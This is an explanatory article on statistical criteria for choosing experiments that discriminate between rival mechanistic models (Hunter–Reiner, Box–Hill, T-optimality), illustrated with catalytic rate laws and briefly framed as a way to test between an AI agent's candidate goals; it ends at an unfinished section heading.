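# The Box–Hill entropy criterion and its successors: choosing experiments between rival models, and tests between an AI agent's candidate goals

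## What problem do these criteria solve?

Model discrimination is the part of experimental design that deals with rival models. These are mathematical models that could explain the same data but are derived from different proposed mechanisms. When the existing data cannot settle which model is right, an investigator needs another experiment at a chosen setting of the controlled conditions, such as temperature, pressure and feed. Only some settings would help tell the models apart, so chemical engineers and statisticians have written design criteria, formulas that score the possible settings in advance so that the investigator can run the highest-scoring one next. Hunter and Reiner proposed a simple criterion in 1965. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) introduced one based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In 1983, Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed one that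 compares the difference between the models' predictions with the uncertainty of those predictions.

### Two rate laws, one set of data

Reactions on solid catalysts supply the standard case. Suppose that gases A and B combine on a surface to form C. In the Langmuir–Hinshelwood mechanism both gases adsorb, that is, bind to the surface, before they react. In the Eley–Rideal mechanism only A adsorbs, and B reacts with it from the gas or from a loosely held layer. Kiani and Wachs (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Understanding Surface Reaction Mechanisms Involved in Heterogeneous Catalysis*, give a rate law for each:

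Langmuir–Hinshelwood: r = k K_A K_B P_A P_B S² / (1 + K_A P_A + K_B P_B)²

Eley–Rideal: r = k K_A P_A P_B S / (1 + K_A P_A)

Here r is the rate at which C forms, P_A and P_B are the pressures of the two gases, S is the density of surface sites, K_A and K_B measure how strongly each gas adsorbs, and k is the rate constant of the surface reaction. The investigator controls the pressures and adjusts k, K_A and K_B to fit the law to the measured rates.

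Kiani and Wachs report that R², the share of the variation in the data that a fit accounts for, commonly exceeds 0.9 for both laws, and that researchers then pick the mechanism with the higher value. They advise against this. The Langmuir–Hinshelwood law has one more adjustable constant, so it usually fits better even when the reaction follows the other mechanism.

A small calculation shows how close the fits can be. It fixes P_B at 1 kPa and sets S to 1. The Langmuir–Hinshelwood law has k = 225, K_A = 0.176 and K_B = 1, and the Eley–Rideal law has k = 50 and K_A = 0.2, with all constants in arbitrary but consistent units.

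| Pressure of A (kPa) | Langmuir–Hinshelwood rate | Eley–Rideal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.54 | 4.55 |
| 1 | 8.36 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 14.32 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 17.0 | 45.5 |

An investigator who has worked only between 0.5 and 2 kPa would need to measure rates to within about 0.03 to see any difference between the two laws. At 50 kPa, Eley–Rideal predicts well over twice the rate that Langmuir–Hinshelwood does. Under Langmuir–Hinshelwood the rate peaks near 11 kPa and then falls, because A displaces B from the surface, whereas under Eley–Rideal it levels off.

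High pressure doesn't always distinguish the two laws, though. Kiani and Wachs warn that molecules which block the surface without reacting can also make the rate fall. In their calculations, when A adsorbs strongly, the two laws can stay within a factor of ten of each other as A's pressure goes from 0.5 to 50. They suggest also varying the number of surface sites. Doubling the sites quadruples the rate if the slow step joins two adsorbed molecules, but only doubles it under Eley–Rideal. Many papers had attributed nitrogen oxide removal with ammonia to Eley–Rideal, but in one study of the reaction, the rate quadrupled when the number of sites doubled.

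### What a mechanistic model is for

Someone who only wanted rates between 0.5 and 2 kPa could use either law, or even a quadratic curve, but an engineer planning a reactor at 50 kPa has to know whether to expect a rate of 17 or 45. In *Model Discrimination and Criticism with Single-Response Data*, Stewart, Henson and Box (1996) compare an empirical model, such as the quadratic, to a "mathematical French curve", after the template that draftsmen use to draw a smooth line through points. They define a true mechanistic model as one that gives the exact expected measurement at every setting, using constants with a physical meaning such as activation energies. They treat it as an ideal that investigators may never reach, but one worth pursuing in order to understand the process and to extrapolate beyond the data. Extrapolation is risky with any model, but it becomes more meaningful as the model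 gets closer to the actual mechanism.

The same difficulty arises with a trained AI agent. Several hypotheses about its goal may fit its behavior in training, because the candidate goals call for the same actions in every training situation. They may call for different actions in other situations, so the experimenter has to choose which situation to test the agent in.

### The quantities in the calculation

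The *response* is what the experiment measures, here the rate. Repeated measurements at one setting differ, and the *noise variance* is their variance. Three repeats of 27.7, 28.0 and 28.3, for example, give an estimate of 0.09. We assume the true noise variance is 0.1 at every pressure.

Each model's constants are estimated from noisy data, so its predicted mean is also uncertain. The *prediction variance* measures this uncertainty. Suppose the investigator has made eight runs at each of the three lowest pressures in the table. The usual linear approximation then gives a prediction variance of at most 0.0125 at 1 kPa, which is inside the range of the data. At 10 kPa it gives 2.9 for Langmuir–Hinshelwood and 2.0 for Eley–Rideal, twenty to thirty times the noise variance. A wide gap between the two models' predictions is less useful for telling them apart where the prediction variances are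 large.

Adding the two variances gives the variance of each model's *predictive distribution* for the next measurement. At 10 kPa, both distributions are normal, with mean 28.0 and variance 3.0 for Langmuir–Hinshelwood, and mean 33.3 and variance 2.1 for Eley–Rideal.

Now let the measurement come in at 30. The *likelihood* of a model is the density that its predictive distribution assigned to the value observed: 0.118 for Langmuir–Hinshelwood and 0.021 for Eley–Rideal. Bayes' theorem turns likelihoods into *posterior probabilities*, the probabilities of the models after the data, given that one of the listed models is true:

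posterior of model i = (prior of i × likelihood of i) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all models)

With equal priors, Langmuir–Hinshelwood rises from 0.50 to 0.85.

*Entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. Two equally probable models have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. After the measurement, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15 and the entropy is 0.42 nats, a reduction of 0.27. A planner doesn't know the result before the run, so they have to average the reduction in entropy over the possible results. This average is the *expected information gain*, and for two models it cannot exceed 0.693 nats.

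The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far apart two distributions lie. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, over measurements drawn from the first of them. For normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ it comes to

D(1‖2) = ½ [ ln(v₂/v₁) + v₁/v₂ − 1 + (m₁ − m₂)²/v₂ ]

At 10 kPa, the divergence from the Langmuir–Hinshelwood distribution to the Eley–Rideal distribution is 6.7 nats, and the divergence in the opposite direction is 4.7 nats. Their sum, 11.4 nats, is the *symmetric divergence*.

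### Why good estimation can be poor discrimination

Before statisticians turned to rival models, they had a well-developed theory of experiments for estimating the constants of a nonlinear model that the investigator already trusted. *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions* (Cochran, 1972) reviews this theory. Box and Lucas proposed its central criterion in 1959. It uses a matrix X that holds the sensitivity of each predicted response to each constant. The investigator chooses the settings that maximize the determinant of XᵀX, which makes the joint confidence region for the constants as small as possible. Box and Lucas worked out plans with only as many settings as constants, and later work on several chemical examples found that the best use of extra runs was to repeat those same settings. Cochran notes that Box and Lucas themselves recognized a drawback of such a plan, which is that it offers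 no test of whether the model fits.

With P_B fixed, each of the two rate laws has two free constants. Suppose an investigator assumes Eley–Rideal is correct, has no earlier data and can use pressures up to 50 kPa. The Box–Lucas criterion then selects 50 kPa, where the expected rate is 45.5, and 4.17 kPa, where it is half that, 22.7. But a Langmuir–Hinshelwood law with refitted constants gives exactly the same two rates, so repeating the runs at those pressures cannot distinguish the laws, however many times it is done. One run at 20 kPa might, since Eley–Rideal predicts 40.0 there and the refitted Langmuir–Hinshelwood law predicts 48.4. The predictions in the table differ widely at 50 kPa only because runs at low pressure had constrained the Langmuir–Hinshelwood constants.

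Conversely, a setting that separates the models may reveal little about the constants of the model that is kept. In *A joint model-based experimental design approach for the identification of kinetic models*, Galvanin, Cao and colleagues (2016) treat discrimination and estimation as separate objectives and compute a trade-off curve with the best experiment for each at opposite ends. Cochran describes an earlier compromise, proposed by Hill, Hunter and Wichern in 1968, that weights the two aims. It puts all the weight on discrimination while the models are equally probable and shifts it to estimation as one model becomes more probable. In the simplest version of their formula, when the more probable of two models has a probability of 0.85, discrimination gets a weight of 0.30.

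### The sequential loop

Every criterion needs fitted models, and every new measurement changes the fits. Investigators therefore usually design one experiment at a time:

1. Fit every model to all the data so far.
2. Apply an adequacy test to each model, which asks whether it fits the data within the noise, whatever its rivals do.
3. Score the possible experiments with the design criterion, using the models that remain.
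4. Run the experiment with the highest score.
5. Refit every model with the new measurement included, and update the verdict on each.
6. Stop if one model has won, if all have failed, or if no available experiment can separate the survivors. Otherwise return to step 2.

The adequacy test usually compares a sum of squared residuals, each divided by its noise variance, with a chi-squared distribution. Donckels, De Pauw and colleagues (2009), in *An anticipatory approach to optimal experimental design for model discrimination*, give an example with two mechanisms for the enzyme glucokinase: one in which its two substrates bind in either order, and an ordered one in which glucose must bind first. They simulated 80 measurements from the ordered mechanism and fitted four constants in each model. The sums were 57.1 for the wrong model and 56.9 for the right one, against a rejection limit of 97.35.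 Both models passed, and the difference of 0.2 was too small to choose between them.

With more models, early results can be even more confusing. Schwaab, Silva and colleagues (2006), in *A new approach for sequential experimental design for model discrimination*, simulated the water–gas shift reaction, which turns carbon monoxide and steam into carbon dioxide and hydrogen, and fitted thirteen published rate laws to the data. They gave each law a percentage share based on the quality of its fit, which is not a Bayesian posterior probability. After eight conventional preliminary runs, ten laws were still above the 2.5% cutoff for discarding a model. The law that had generated the data had a 12.6% share, behind two wrong laws at 13.7% each, so an investigator who stopped there and chose a leading law would have chosen a wrong one.

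The third exit in step 6 matters in practice because the rival models may be impossible to tell apart at the pressures and temperatures the equipment allows. An experimenter who takes the second exit goes back to the chemistry to develop new models.

### Design criterion and decision rule

This loop uses a design criterion to rank settings in step 3, before the measurement is made, and a separate decision rule to accept or discard models once the data are in. Sidik, in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, states the two separately for rival linear models. The criterion selects the next experiment with the largest expected Kullback–Leibler information, and the decision rule selects the model with the largest posterior probability when sampling ends.

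Choosing an experiment and judging the models are easy to confuse because the Box–Hill procedure uses posterior probabilities for both, first as weights in the criterion and then to judge the models after the experiment. Schwaab and colleagues point out that the Buzzi-Ferraris–Forzatti procedure needs additional statistical tests to judge the models.

The choice of decision rule can change the outcome even when the experiments are identical. After the measurement of 30 at 10 kPa, Langmuir–Hinshelwood has a posterior probability of 0.85, so a rule that accepts a model only above 0.95 requires more data. Another rule might discard any model whose central 95% predictive range misses the measurement. Under that rule the investigator can stop, because 30 falls outside the range for Eley–Rideal (30.5 to 36.1) but inside the range for Langmuir–Hinshelwood (24.6 to 31.4). Rules can also disagree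 on real data. Galvanin and colleagues had three candidate models and 21 preliminary runs on the oxidation of methanol over silver. Ranking by closeness of fit favored the most complex model, with a share of 39%, while the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra constants, favored the simplest. So when a study reports that one procedure needed fewer runs than another, the reason may be a laxer decision rule rather than better-chosen experiments.

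A decision rule can also be used without a design criterion. Stewart and colleagues ran no new experiments. They fitted eighteen rival models to 40 published measurements of a hydrogenation reaction and computed posterior probabilities of 0.605, 0.213 and 0.167 for the leading three. They also tested each model's goodness of fit, because posterior probabilities only compare the models on the list. If all eighteen had fitted badly, the least bad could still have had a high probability.

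## How did Hunter and Reiner choose the next experiment?

### The rule for two models

Hunter and Reiner's rule is to measure where the two fitted models disagree most. At the scoring step of the sequential loop, the investigator picks the setting x that maximizes

D(x) = [ŷ₁(x) − ŷ₂(x)]²

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the means that the two models predict after the latest refit to all the data.

Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, connects the squared difference to the power of a statistical test. Suppose the noise is normal with the same variance σ² at every setting, and the constants of both models are known. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictive distributions is then D(x)/2σ², so the setting with the widest gap has the largest divergence and gives the most powerful test. A test on a single run that wrongly rejects model 1 in 5% of cases will correctly reject it,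 if model 2 is true, with probability Φ(gap/σ − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 0.26 when the gap equals one standard deviation of the noise, 0.64 at two and 0.99 at four.

Two models may be hard to tell apart even at the setting where their predictions differ most. Wiens compares two curves that rise and level off, 1 − e⁻ˣ and the closest curve of the Michaelis–Menten form Vx/(K + x), which is common in enzyme kinetics. For x between 0.1 and 5, they differ most at x = 0.3, by about 0.04. With twenty runs at that setting and a test with a 10% false-alarm rate, the probability of detecting the difference is 0.73 if the noise variance is 0.01, but only 0.14 if the variance is 1. Hunter and Reiner's rule selects x = 0.3 in both cases because it ranks the settings without assessing whether the best one is likely to reveal the difference.

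### Why refitting matters

The two rate laws for the surface reaction show how the gap between two models' predictions can change once the result is in. After eight runs at each of 0.5, 1 and 2 kPa, the rule selects the top of the pressure range, 50 kPa, where Eley–Rideal predicts 45.5 and Langmuir–Hinshelwood predicts 17.0. Suppose Eley–Rideal is correct and the run gives 45.5, ignoring noise.

The apparent error of 28.5 in the Langmuir–Hinshelwood prediction came from constants that the low-pressure runs had left poorly determined. When the law is refitted to all 25 runs, it predicts 45.4 at 50 kPa, and the gap at the chosen setting almost vanishes.

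The misfit is now at the low pressures, where the refitted Langmuir–Hinshelwood law is off by about 0.4 at each setting. Eight runs at each setting are enough to reject the law. With a noise variance of 0.1, the misfit adds 39 to the weighted sum of squared residuals, which would average 23 for a correct model and has a 95% rejection limit of 35. If the investigator had made only one run at each low pressure, the misfit would have added about 5, and Langmuir–Hinshelwood would have passed the adequacy test about half the time. The rule would then have selected a pressure near 17 kPa, where the refitted Langmuir–Hinshelwood law predicts 50 and Eley–Rideal predicts 39.

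The result would be far more decisive if Langmuir–Hinshelwood were correct and the run at 50 kPa gave 17.0. An Eley–Rideal curve can only rise and level off, so it cannot fit both 14.3 at 2 kPa and 17.0 at 50 kPa without missing the other points badly. Its best fit adds about 500 to the weighted sum of squares. The same experiment can therefore test one model severely and the other mildly, even though the squared difference is the same whichever is true.

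Schwaab, Monteiro and Pinto (2008), in *Sequential experimental design for model discrimination*, stress that investigators compare models only after re-estimating the constants. They focus on one benefit of refitting, which is that the new run also reduces the prediction variances and so makes the models easier to tell apart.

### Several models and several responses

For more than two models, the usual extension adds up the squared differences over all pairs:

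D(x) = Σ [ŷᵢ(x) − ŷⱼ(x)]², summed over all pairs i < j

Nine models give 36 pairs, and the sum of squared differences over those pairs can be large even when some models make the same prediction. Suppose three models predict 0, 5 and 10 at one setting and 0, 0 and 9 at another. The second setting has the larger sum, 162 against 150, although the first two models predict the same value there. Ranking the settings by their largest single squared difference would put the first ahead, 100 to 81.

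Schwaab and colleagues prefer to work with pairs of models, because an experiment that clearly separates even one pair may let the investigator discard a model. Donckels, De Pauw and colleagues (2012), in *Performance assessment of the anticipatory approach to optimal experimental design*, also work pair by pair. They find the best experiment for each pair and run the one with the highest score.

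Many experiments measure more than one response. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, give the form that Espie and Macchietto used in 1989:

D(x) = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)ᵀ Q (fᵢ − fⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here fᵢ is the list of responses that model i predicts, and Q is a diagonal matrix of weights, one for each response. The formula squares the difference between the models' predictions for each response, multiplies it by that response's weight, and adds the results. Without suitable weights, the units could determine which experiment is chosen. For instance, recording a pressure in pascals instead of kilopascals multiplies its squared difference by a million.

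When the response changes over time, the investigator also sums over the sampling times. In the glucokinase study by Donckels and colleagues, the design of one experiment has three starting concentrations and ten sampling times at least 15 seconds apart. The optimizer adjusts all thirteen numbers together to make the two predicted time courses differ as much as possible.

### A choice between three experiments

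Consider two equally probable models and three possible experiments, A, B and C. The noise variance is 1 in each.

| Experiment | Prediction of model 1 | Prediction of model 2 | Prediction variance of model 1 | Prediction variance of model 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| B | 10 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 24 | 0.25 |

Hunter and Reiner's rule selects A, but B is more likely to identify the right model. At A, each predictive distribution has a variance of 8 + 1 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so the gap of 6 between the predictions is two standard deviations. At B, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the gap of 4 is 2.8 standard deviations. An investigator who runs one experiment and favors the model with the nearer prediction will be wrong 16% of the time with A and 8% of the time with B.

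A loses its advantage once the models are refitted to the new result. Under the usual linear approximation, a model's refitted prediction moves toward the new measurement by a fraction equal to its prediction variance divided by the sum of prediction variance and noise variance. Suppose model 1 is correct and the result is exactly 10. At A, model 2's prediction moves eight-ninths of the way from 16 to 10 and ends at 10.7. At B, it moves halfway from 14 to 10 and ends at 12. The new run adds 36/9 = 4 to model 2's weighted sum of squares at A, and 16/2 = 8 at B. A therefore produces half as much evidence against the wrong model as B does, even though the gap between the predictions is wider at A.

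Box and Hill criticized the rule because, as Olofsson and colleagues summarize the objection, it maximizes the difference between predictions without regard to how much confidence the predictions deserve. The rule ranks experiment C last because the two predictions nearly coincide. The Buzzi-Ferraris–Forzatti criterion also ranks C last, but the Box–Hill criterion ranks it first.

The rule also doesn't account for differences in noise between experiments. Suppose the measurements at A had a noise variance of 25, perhaps because the instrument is unreliable at that temperature. A would still have the highest squared difference, but the gap of 6 would be little more than one standard deviation of the noise. Wiens credits Fedorov and Pazman with extending the rule to unequal noise in 1968. Donckels and colleagues include a version that divides the squared difference by the noise variance or,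 for several responses, weights the differences by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. A would then score 36/25 = 1.44 and B would score 16, so the rule would select B. This correction doesn't help with the numbers in the table, where the noise variance is 1 throughout and the weighted version still selects A.

### The case for the rule

The rule works well when the uncertainties are similar at every setting. If the prediction variances at A were 1, as they are at B, A would be the better experiment and the rule would correctly select it. Schwaab, Monteiro and Pinto call the assumption of constant prediction variance the rule's major drawback. The assumption is least plausible when some possible settings lie far outside the range of the existing data.

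In return, the rule requires no prior probabilities for the models, and once they are fitted, scoring a setting takes only one prediction from each. Computing prediction variances, which the rule doesn't use, normally also requires the derivative of each response with respect to each constant. Olofsson and colleagues point out that many industrial models are old programs that solve large systems of equations and don't readily supply these derivatives. Estimating them by changing each constant slightly and running the program again can take too long. They report that the rule remains popular in practice, mainly because it is simple. Schwaab and colleagues report that simulation studies in the 1970s found no systematic difference between the experiments chosen by the rule and those chosen by the Box–Hill criterion.

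### The link to T-optimality

In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality, which gave the rule a theoretical basis. They assumed that one model is true and its constants are known, and looked for the set of runs that leaves the largest misfit when the rival is refitted as closely as possible. If η is the true model's prediction, η₂ the rival's, θ₂ the rival's constants and wᵢ the share of the runs at setting xᵢ, the T-optimal plan maximizes

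Δ = min over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ [η(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]²

In *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, López-Fidalgo and Tommasi describe an algorithm for finding such a plan. It refits the rival model to the current plan, finds the setting where the two models then differ most, shifts a small share of the runs to that setting, and repeats. When the noise is normal with constant variance, these steps are the same as Hunter and Reiner's, except that the true model's predictions replace measurements. Schwaab and colleagues note that the T-optimal procedure becomes similar to the original rule once the investigator has some initial data. According to Olofsson and colleagues, Atkinson and Fedorov argued that no other design criterion can produce T-optimal plans.

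Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, give an example where the true curve is 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is a straight line. Runs at −1 and 1 alone could not distinguish the two, because the line 1 + 2x passes through the curve at both points. The T-optimal plans use −1, −½, ½ and 1, or three of these settings. The closest line is then 1 + 1.75x, which misses the curve by 0.25 at all four. Dette and Titoff prove that T-optimal runs always lie where the rival's closest approximation to the true curve has its largest error. They also show that such plans often have too few settings to estimate every constant of the larger model, as when three settings are used for a general cubic, which has four constants.

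T-optimality requires the investigator to say in advance which model is true. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* (2017) objects that this runs counter to the purpose of the experiment. The choice of model can matter a great deal. In the rate-law example, the run at 50 kPa adds 39 to the wrong model's sum of squares if Eley–Rideal is true and about 500 if Langmuir–Hinshelwood is. In 1991, Ponce de Leon and Atkinson proposed treating each model in turn as true and averaging the results using prior probabilities. Schwaab and colleagues warn that this can require extensive computation, because the investigator must refit the other models for every set of conditions considered.

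Hunter and Reiner's rule avoids this choice because the squared difference is the same whichever prediction is subtracted from the other, and the rule uses real measurements in place of the true model's predictions. But T-optimality treats the true model's constants as known, so it doesn't justify choosing experiment A, where both predictions are too uncertain for a gap of 6 to mean much.

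## What does the Box–Hill criterion compute?

The Box–Hill criterion accounts for the prediction uncertainty that Hunter and Reiner's rule leaves out. It scores an experiment by an upper bound on its expected information gain. According to *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968), Box and Hill set out to maximize the gain itself, but it involves a difficult integral, so they maximized the bound instead.

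### The expected information gain

Let pᵢ be the current probability of model i, and let fᵢ(y) be the density that its predictive distribution assigns to a result y at the setting under consideration. The planner doesn't know which model is right, so the planner's own density for the result is a mixture of the models' densities:

g(y) = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(y)

If the result is y, Bayes' theorem changes the probability of model i from pᵢ to pᵢ fᵢ(y)/g(y). Putting both sets of probabilities into the entropy formula and averaging the fall over the possible results, each weighted by g(y), gives the expected information gain:

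R = Σ pᵢ ∫ fᵢ(y) ln[fᵢ(y)/g(y)] dy

Each integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one model's predictive distribution to the mixture. If all the models predict the same distribution, every fᵢ equals g and the gain is zero. If their distributions don't overlap, any result identifies the right model, and the gain equals the current entropy. The gain can't exceed this entropy, which is 0.693 nats for two equally probable models and ln M for M of them.

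In experiment B from the earlier comparison, the predictive distributions of models 1 and 2 have means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 2. A result of 10 would raise the probability of model 1 from 0.50 to 0.98 and cut the entropy from 0.693 to 0.090 nats. A result of 12, halfway between the two means, would leave the entropy at 0.693 nats. The average entropy over all possible results is 0.19 nats, so the expected gain is 0.50 nats.

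### The logarithm of a mixture

Olofsson and colleagues write the same quantity as the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the separate predictive distributions. When those distributions are normal, the average is easy to compute, because a normal distribution with variance s has entropy ½ ln(2πe s). The entropy of the mixture has no closed form, because its integral contains ln(p₁f₁ + p₂f₂), the logarithm of a weighted sum of normal densities.

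A computer can now evaluate this integral almost instantly for a single response, but the work grows quickly with the number of responses. For ten responses, a grid of 50 values for each would have 50¹⁰ points, or about 10¹⁷. The general criterion also integrates over each model's constants. In *Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments*, Hoffmann considers it intractable to approximate numerically for all but very simple problems.

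### The upper bound

Jensen's inequality removes the logarithm of the sum. The logarithm of a weighted average is never smaller than the weighted average of the logarithms:

ln Σ pⱼ fⱼ ≥ Σ pⱼ ln fⱼ

The gain R contains −ln g, so replacing ln g with the smaller quantity on the right can only make the result larger:

R ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ ∫ fᵢ [ln fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ln fⱼ] dy = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ D(i‖j)

Here D(i‖j) is the divergence from model i's predictive distribution to model j's. It is zero when i and j are the same model. Grouping the other terms in pairs gives the Box–Hill criterion:

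score = Σ pᵢ pⱼ [D(i‖j) + D(j‖i)], summed over all pairs i < j

The bracket is the symmetric divergence, which has a closed form for normal distributions. The score is therefore the sum of these divergences over all pairs of models, each weighted by the product of the two models' probabilities. If three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.18 for the two most probable models, 0.06 for the most and least probable, and 0.03 for the two least probable. A given divergence therefore counts six times as much between the two most probable models as between the two least probable. With only two models, the single weight is the same at every setting, so the probabilities change the size of the scores but not how they rank the settings.

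Meeter and colleagues show that the same formula can be derived without entropy. D(i‖j) is the average amount by which a run raises the log likelihood ratio in favor of model i over model j when model i is true. Someone who knew that model i was true, but not which rival would be hardest to reject, might choose the run that maximizes the sum of pⱼ D(i‖j) over the rivals. Multiplying that sum by pᵢ, the probability that model i is true, and adding up over all the models gives the Box–Hill score. The score is therefore exactly a weighted average of the evidence that a run should produce for the true model, although it is only a bound on the expected fall in entropy.

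The entropy and evidence measures differ when a result strongly favors one model. At experiment B, a result of 10 has a density of 0.282 under model 1 and 0.005 under model 2. The logarithm of the average density is −1.94, but the average of the two logarithms is −3.27, so the inequality overstates that result's contribution by 1.33. At a result of 12, the overstatement is zero because the two densities are equal.

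### The formula for normal distributions

Let s₁ and s₂ be the total variances of two predictive distributions, each the sum of noise variance and prediction variance, and let d be the difference between their means. Adding the divergences in the two directions cancels the logarithms and leaves

symmetric divergence = ½ [ (s₁ − s₂)²/(s₁s₂) + d² (1/s₁ + 1/s₂) ]

The part with d² divides the squared gap between the predictions by the variance of each and adds the two results. A gap of 6 gives 8 at experiment A, where both variances are 9, but a gap of only 4 gives 16 at experiment B, where both are 2. If the total variance is the same for both models and at every setting, this part is proportional to the squared gap and the other part is zero, so the criterion chooses the same experiment as Hunter and Reiner's rule.

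The part with (s₁ − s₂)² is positive whenever the variances differ, even if the means are the same. It equals s₁/s₂ + s₂/s₁ − 2, so it depends only on the ratio of the variances. It is included because a difference in spread can also help tell the models apart. If one model predicts a result close to 10 and the other allows anything from 0 to 20, a result of 18 is strong evidence for the second model. At experiment C, where the total variances are 1.25 and 25 and the means differ by only 0.5, this part contributes 18.05 and the difference in means only 0.21.

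Yousefi, Pronzato and colleagues (2022), in *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models*, use the same two ingredients to choose between two statistical models for interpolating data. They define the symmetric divergence as the average of the two directions rather than their sum, which halves every value but doesn't change the choice of experiment. Schwaab and colleagues and Olofsson and colleagues omit the factor of ½ from the Box–Hill criterion. This doesn't change the ranking of experiments either, but it gives twice the bound, so their values need to be halved before they are compared with a gain in nats.

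### Where the prediction variances come from

The formula needs a prediction variance for each model at each setting. The usual method treats a model as linear in its constants close to their fitted values. Let h(x) be the list of sensitivities at setting x, meaning the derivatives of the predicted response with respect to each constant. With n runs so far and noise variance σ², the covariance matrix of the constants is approximately

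C = [ Σ h(xₙ) h(xₙ)ᵀ / σ² ]⁻¹, summed over the runs so far

and the prediction variance at a new setting x is h(x)ᵀ C h(x). Meeter and colleagues state the assumptions under which Box and Hill derived the normal predictive distribution: normal noise, near-linearity around the fitted constants, and prior distributions for the constants that are roughly flat in that region.

For example, fitting the Eley–Rideal law from the surface-reaction example to the 24 runs at low pressure gives k = 50 and K_A = 0.2. Inverting the matrix gives standard deviations of 3.8 for k and 0.020 for K_A, with a correlation of −0.996 between them, so a higher k can fit the data nearly as well if K_A is lower.

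At 1 kPa, raising k by one standard deviation increases the predicted rate by 0.63, and lowering K_A by one standard deviation reduces it by 0.69. The two changes almost cancel, so the prediction variance is only 0.007. At 10 kPa, the same changes add 2.5 and subtract 1.1, so they no longer cancel and the prediction variance rises to 2.0.

The linear approximation can be badly wrong far from the data. At 50 kPa it gives prediction variances of 9.2 for Eley–Rideal and 4.3 for Langmuir–Hinshelwood. For the run of 45.5 considered earlier, it implies that refitting would add 186 to the Langmuir–Hinshelwood sum of squares. The actual increase is 39, because the real curve can bend further than its linear version suggests. For the run of 17.0, the approximation implies an increase of 87 for Eley–Rideal, but the actual increase is about 500.

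Hoffmann is also concerned that the standard covariance formula assumes the model is either correct or locally linear. In a discrimination problem, most of the models are wrong by definition, and many are nonlinear. He derives an alternative formula that also uses second derivatives. In a simulation study with twelve models of the water–gas shift reaction, his formula estimated the uncertainty of the constants better than the standard one, except when there was little data. This exception matters because model discrimination often starts with few runs.

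Sampling many possible values of the constants avoids linearization, but it can take longer than the experiment. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, report a case with four models of ten constants each. One sampling method took six days to compute predictive distributions for just two sets of the four models. A physical experiment in their field, the study of how the body processes drugs, takes about one to four days.

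### Updating the probabilities and stopping

After a run, the investigator updates the models' probabilities with Bayes' theorem, calculating each model's likelihood from its predictive distribution before the run. Refitting a model moves its predictions toward the new measurement, so a likelihood calculated after refitting would overstate how well a poor model had predicted the result.

Suppose the investigator gives the two models equal starting probabilities, runs experiment B and measures 10.6. The density of this result is 16 times as high under model 1 as under model 2, so the probability of model 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.94. Refitting then moves each prediction halfway to the measurement, from 10 to 10.3 for model 1 and from 14 to 12.3 for model 2, and reduces each prediction's variance from 1 to 0.5.

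The score for repeating B has dropped from 2.0 to 0.14 because the gap between the predictions has halved and the product of the two models' probabilities has fallen from 0.25 to 0.054. If the investigator repeats B anyway and measures 10.9, the probability of model 1 rises to 0.97.

Schwaab and colleagues give 0.95 as an example of a stopping threshold, and this investigator has now passed it. Olofsson and colleagues describe the rule as continuing until one model's probability is close to 1 or the experimental budget runs out. In their simulations, Meeter and colleagues stopped when the leading hypothesis was 99 times as likely as its strongest rival. With two models and equal priors, this is a posterior probability of 0.99.

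A threshold of 0.99 on the posterior probability doesn't always give an error rate of 1%. It nearly did when Meeter and colleagues simulated normal populations with known means and variance, where 34 of 3,034 runs (1.1%) ended with the wrong hypothesis across all the design procedures they compared. They then had the procedures distinguish an exponential curve from polynomials whose constants also had to be estimated. After twenty preliminary runs, the Box–Hill procedure rejected the true exponential in 5 of 100 simulations at the same threshold, or in 3 of 100 if it dropped poor models along the way. Raising the threshold to 9,999 to 1 reduced the errors to 2 without dropping models and 0 with it. Two errors in 100 is still far more than one in ten thousand, so the posterior probability isn't a guaranteed error rate when the constants have to be estimated.

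### Several responses at once

Prasad and Someswara Rao extended the criterion to several responses in 1977. With the factor of ½ restored, their form is

score = ½ Σ pᵢ pⱼ { tr(Sᵢ Sⱼ⁻¹ + Sⱼ Sᵢ⁻¹ − 2I) + (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)ᵀ (Sᵢ⁻¹ + Sⱼ⁻¹) (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ) }, summed over all pairs i < j

Here ŷᵢ is the list of responses that model i predicts, Sᵢ is their total covariance matrix (noise plus prediction uncertainty), I is the identity matrix, and tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). With one response, the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the responses are uncorrelated under every model, it adds up the scores of the separate responses.

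Correlations between responses can change the score a great deal. Suppose two responses each have a total variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 under both models. If model 2 predicts 1 more than model 1 for both responses, the symmetric divergence is 1.05. If it predicts 1 more for one response and 1 less for the other, the divergence is 20, because errors often shift the two measurements in the same direction but seldom in opposite directions. The multi-response version of Hunter and Reiner's rule, with its diagonal matrix of weights, gives both cases the same score. Prasad and Someswara Rao's form also needs no weights to correct for units, since a change of units alters the covariances along with the predictions.

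### The three experiments scored

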